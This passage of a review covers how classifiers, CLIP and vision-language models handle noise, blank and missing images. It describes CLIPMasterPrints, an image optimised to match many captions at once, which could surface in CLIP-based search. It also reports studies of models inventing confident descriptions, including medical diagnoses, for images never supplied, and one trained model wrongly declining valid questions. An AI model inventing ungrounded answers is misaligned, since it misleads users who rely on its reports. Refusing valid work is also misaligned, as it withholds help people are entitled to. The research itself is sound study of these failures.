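The drift that Kang and colleagues describe is a possible reason. Suppose a photograph's 768 features each vary by about 1 around its class mean. The photograph is then typically √768, or about 28, from that mean. If a black picture produces features near the average of all classes, and that average is only 15 from the nearest class mean, the black picture looks more typical of that class than almost any photograph. A Gaussian unit centred on that class mean would also respond more strongly to the black picture. The same drift would make the softmax less confident. Drift can't be the whole explanation, because one of the three failing scores subtracts the distance to the overall average, which should help detect a picture near that average.

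A score based on the angle between a picture's features and the class means was more reliable, failing more than one test on only 7 of the 26 classifiers.

Spratling (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers*, proposes a stricter comparison. Each network gets one rejection threshold, set on ordinary test pictures and then applied to damaged pictures, adversarial examples, unfamiliar objects and four kinds of unrecognisable image: uniform noise, random blobs, shuffled pixels and pictures with scrambled frequency patterns. A rejection counts as correct only if the label would have been wrong. Spratling trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and concludes that even those with training meant to make them robust are "extremely vulnerable" to some kinds of data. This conclusion covers all the kinds of data together, so it does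 not show how confident the networks were on noise.

The ImageNet results date from 2023 and don't cover classifiers released since.

### Captions in place of classes

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a caption matches a picture. One network turns the picture into a vector, another turns the caption into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so to classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class and chooses the class whose caption scores highest.

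CLIP resembles the radial classifiers because the best caption is the stored point nearest to the picture. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × (cosine), so the caption with the highest cosine is also the nearest. But even a well-matched picture and caption have a cosine of only about 0.3, or a distance of about 1.18. The picture vectors and the caption vectors occupy separate regions, which is known as the modality gap.

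*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) compared ten famous paintings and an image of random noise with the paintings' titles. Each painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title. The noise scored between 0.12 and 0.18 with the titles, about as high as a painting with the wrong title, and 0.28 with the caption "Random noise image".

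How confident the model seems about this noise therefore depends on which captions it is given. With only the ten titles, multiplying the scores by 100 and applying a softmax gives the "Mona Lisa" a probability of roughly 0.8, because its score of 0.18 is slightly above the others. This figure is rough because the published scores have only two decimals. Adding the noise caption gives that caption a probability above 0.999. In a model of this kind, adding a caption can therefore create a rubbish class, at least for rubbish that a caption can describe.

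Freiberger and colleagues optimised a single image to score highly with all ten painting titles at once, always improving its lowest score. The best image scored at least 0.54 with every title, far above any painting's score with its own title, though people would see none of the ten paintings in it. Its distance from each title is about 0.95, while the real paintings are about 1.2 from theirs. Real pictures lie far from every caption, and a search can find images that lie closer. The fooling images also scored highly with related captions that the search had not used. Narrowing the modality gap made them less effective.

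A stored point thus protects against such a search only if genuine examples lie close to it, as they do for a Gaussian unit centred on a training digit. An image found this way is also more dangerous than the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, which each imitated one class, because it could come up first for many different queries in a picture library that uses CLIP for searching.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested two CLIP models with ImageNet's class names as captions. Using the highest cosine as the score, the models failed 14 and 15 of the 17 tests. After a softmax over the cosines, they failed none and one. The highest cosine may work less well here than the paintings suggest because a search over 1,000 captions has many more chances to find a fairly good match, and ordinary photographs may match their class names less well than famous paintings match their titles. The softmax measures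 how far the best caption stands out from the rest, but its values are tiny. A cosine of 0.3 against 999 others at 0.1 gives a probability of 0.0012, compared with 0.001 when all the cosines are equal. The softmax score therefore succeeds at ranking real pictures above noise, but its confidence is low on both.

### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in text, so it can reply that the picture shows only noise. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025) tested whether several models would do this when sorting 1,000 ImageNet photographs into the ten CIFAR-10 categories under increasing Gaussian noise. When instructed to return "unknown" for ambiguous images, the models rejected more pictures as the noise increased. Without that instruction, older and smaller models, such as Llama and the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen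 2.5, invented labels, while larger ones often still rejected ambiguous pictures.

Stated confidence is less dependable. In one example from *Know What You do not Know* (2025), Claude had to identify where a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto was taken. As blur increased, it still answered Japan, but its stated confidence fell from 90 to 70 per cent. With more blur, it answered Lake Como in Italy, with 75 per cent confidence. In a similar example with Gaussian noise, GPT-4V first answered correctly, then became confused and finally refused to answer, describing the picture as multicoloured noise. These are single cases, but blur seems to have left enough of the scene visible for Claude to guess a location.

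Other studies use blank images. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) gave nine openly available models a total of 9,000 questions with blank images. The models refused 47.8 per cent of the time. In another 28.1 per cent of cases, the blank image registered in the model and changed its output probabilities, but the model still gave an invented answer. In a study with human judges, 80 per cent of these answers contained no hint that the image was blank. In most of the remaining cases, the answer depended little on the image. Results varied widely by model, with the Qwen3-VL models refusing 93 to 98 per cent of the time and Pixtral-12B answering 72 per cent of the time.

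Models can handle a missing image worse than a blank one. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three models, including Qwen3-VL-32B, refused none of the 1,300 questions whose pictures were missing. A fourth, Gemma-4-31B, refused all 300 questions about consistency and 293 of 300 about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 about counting. Only explicit statements that the picture was needed counted as refusals. The difference between the two Qwen results may come partly from the questions, since Gemma's refusal rate varied so much by question type.

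In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured the same failure in leading commercial models. They wrote questions about pictures in 20 categories, supplied no picture, and counted how often the models described visual details without expressing doubt. With no special instructions, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants did this more than 60 per cent of the time on average. Adding instructions common in benchmark tests raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models.

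When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of several kinds of medical image, without supplying the image, it named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often overall than normal findings. If most patients were healthy, a model that followed class frequencies would usually have answered "normal". The wording of a question can give clues to the answer, though. On six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy without the pictures, and GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image was missing and that it should guess. A good score therefore doesn't establish that an answer came from the picture.

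The rates reported by Asadi and colleagues are for missing images and can't be applied to static. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested noise in a task where models choose an action from a camera frame. Its agreement score is presumably the share of frames on which the model chooses the same action as with the real image. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.396 with a blank image, with noise and with no image at all, as one would expect if it fell back on one default action each time. Kimi K3 scored 0.188 on noise, but this means little because its chosen action varied on 79 per cent of identical frames. The task requires an action and doesn't measure confidence. None of these studies establishes how often the leading commercial models of 2026 would confidently describe pure static.

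Training can reduce the invented answers. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, showed models each training question with its proper image, a blank one and two kinds of wrong image, and trained them to decline in the last three cases. Before training, the models answered between 45 and 88 per cent of held-out questions with invalid images as if the images were valid. After training, they did so for 3 to 18 per cent. General training in refusing did not have this effect. The improvement depended on training with the invalid images, much as a classifier's improvement depends on the choice of outliers. Here too, the added caution had a drawback, as one model wrongly declined between 3.5 and 25 per cent of questions with valid images across four training runs.
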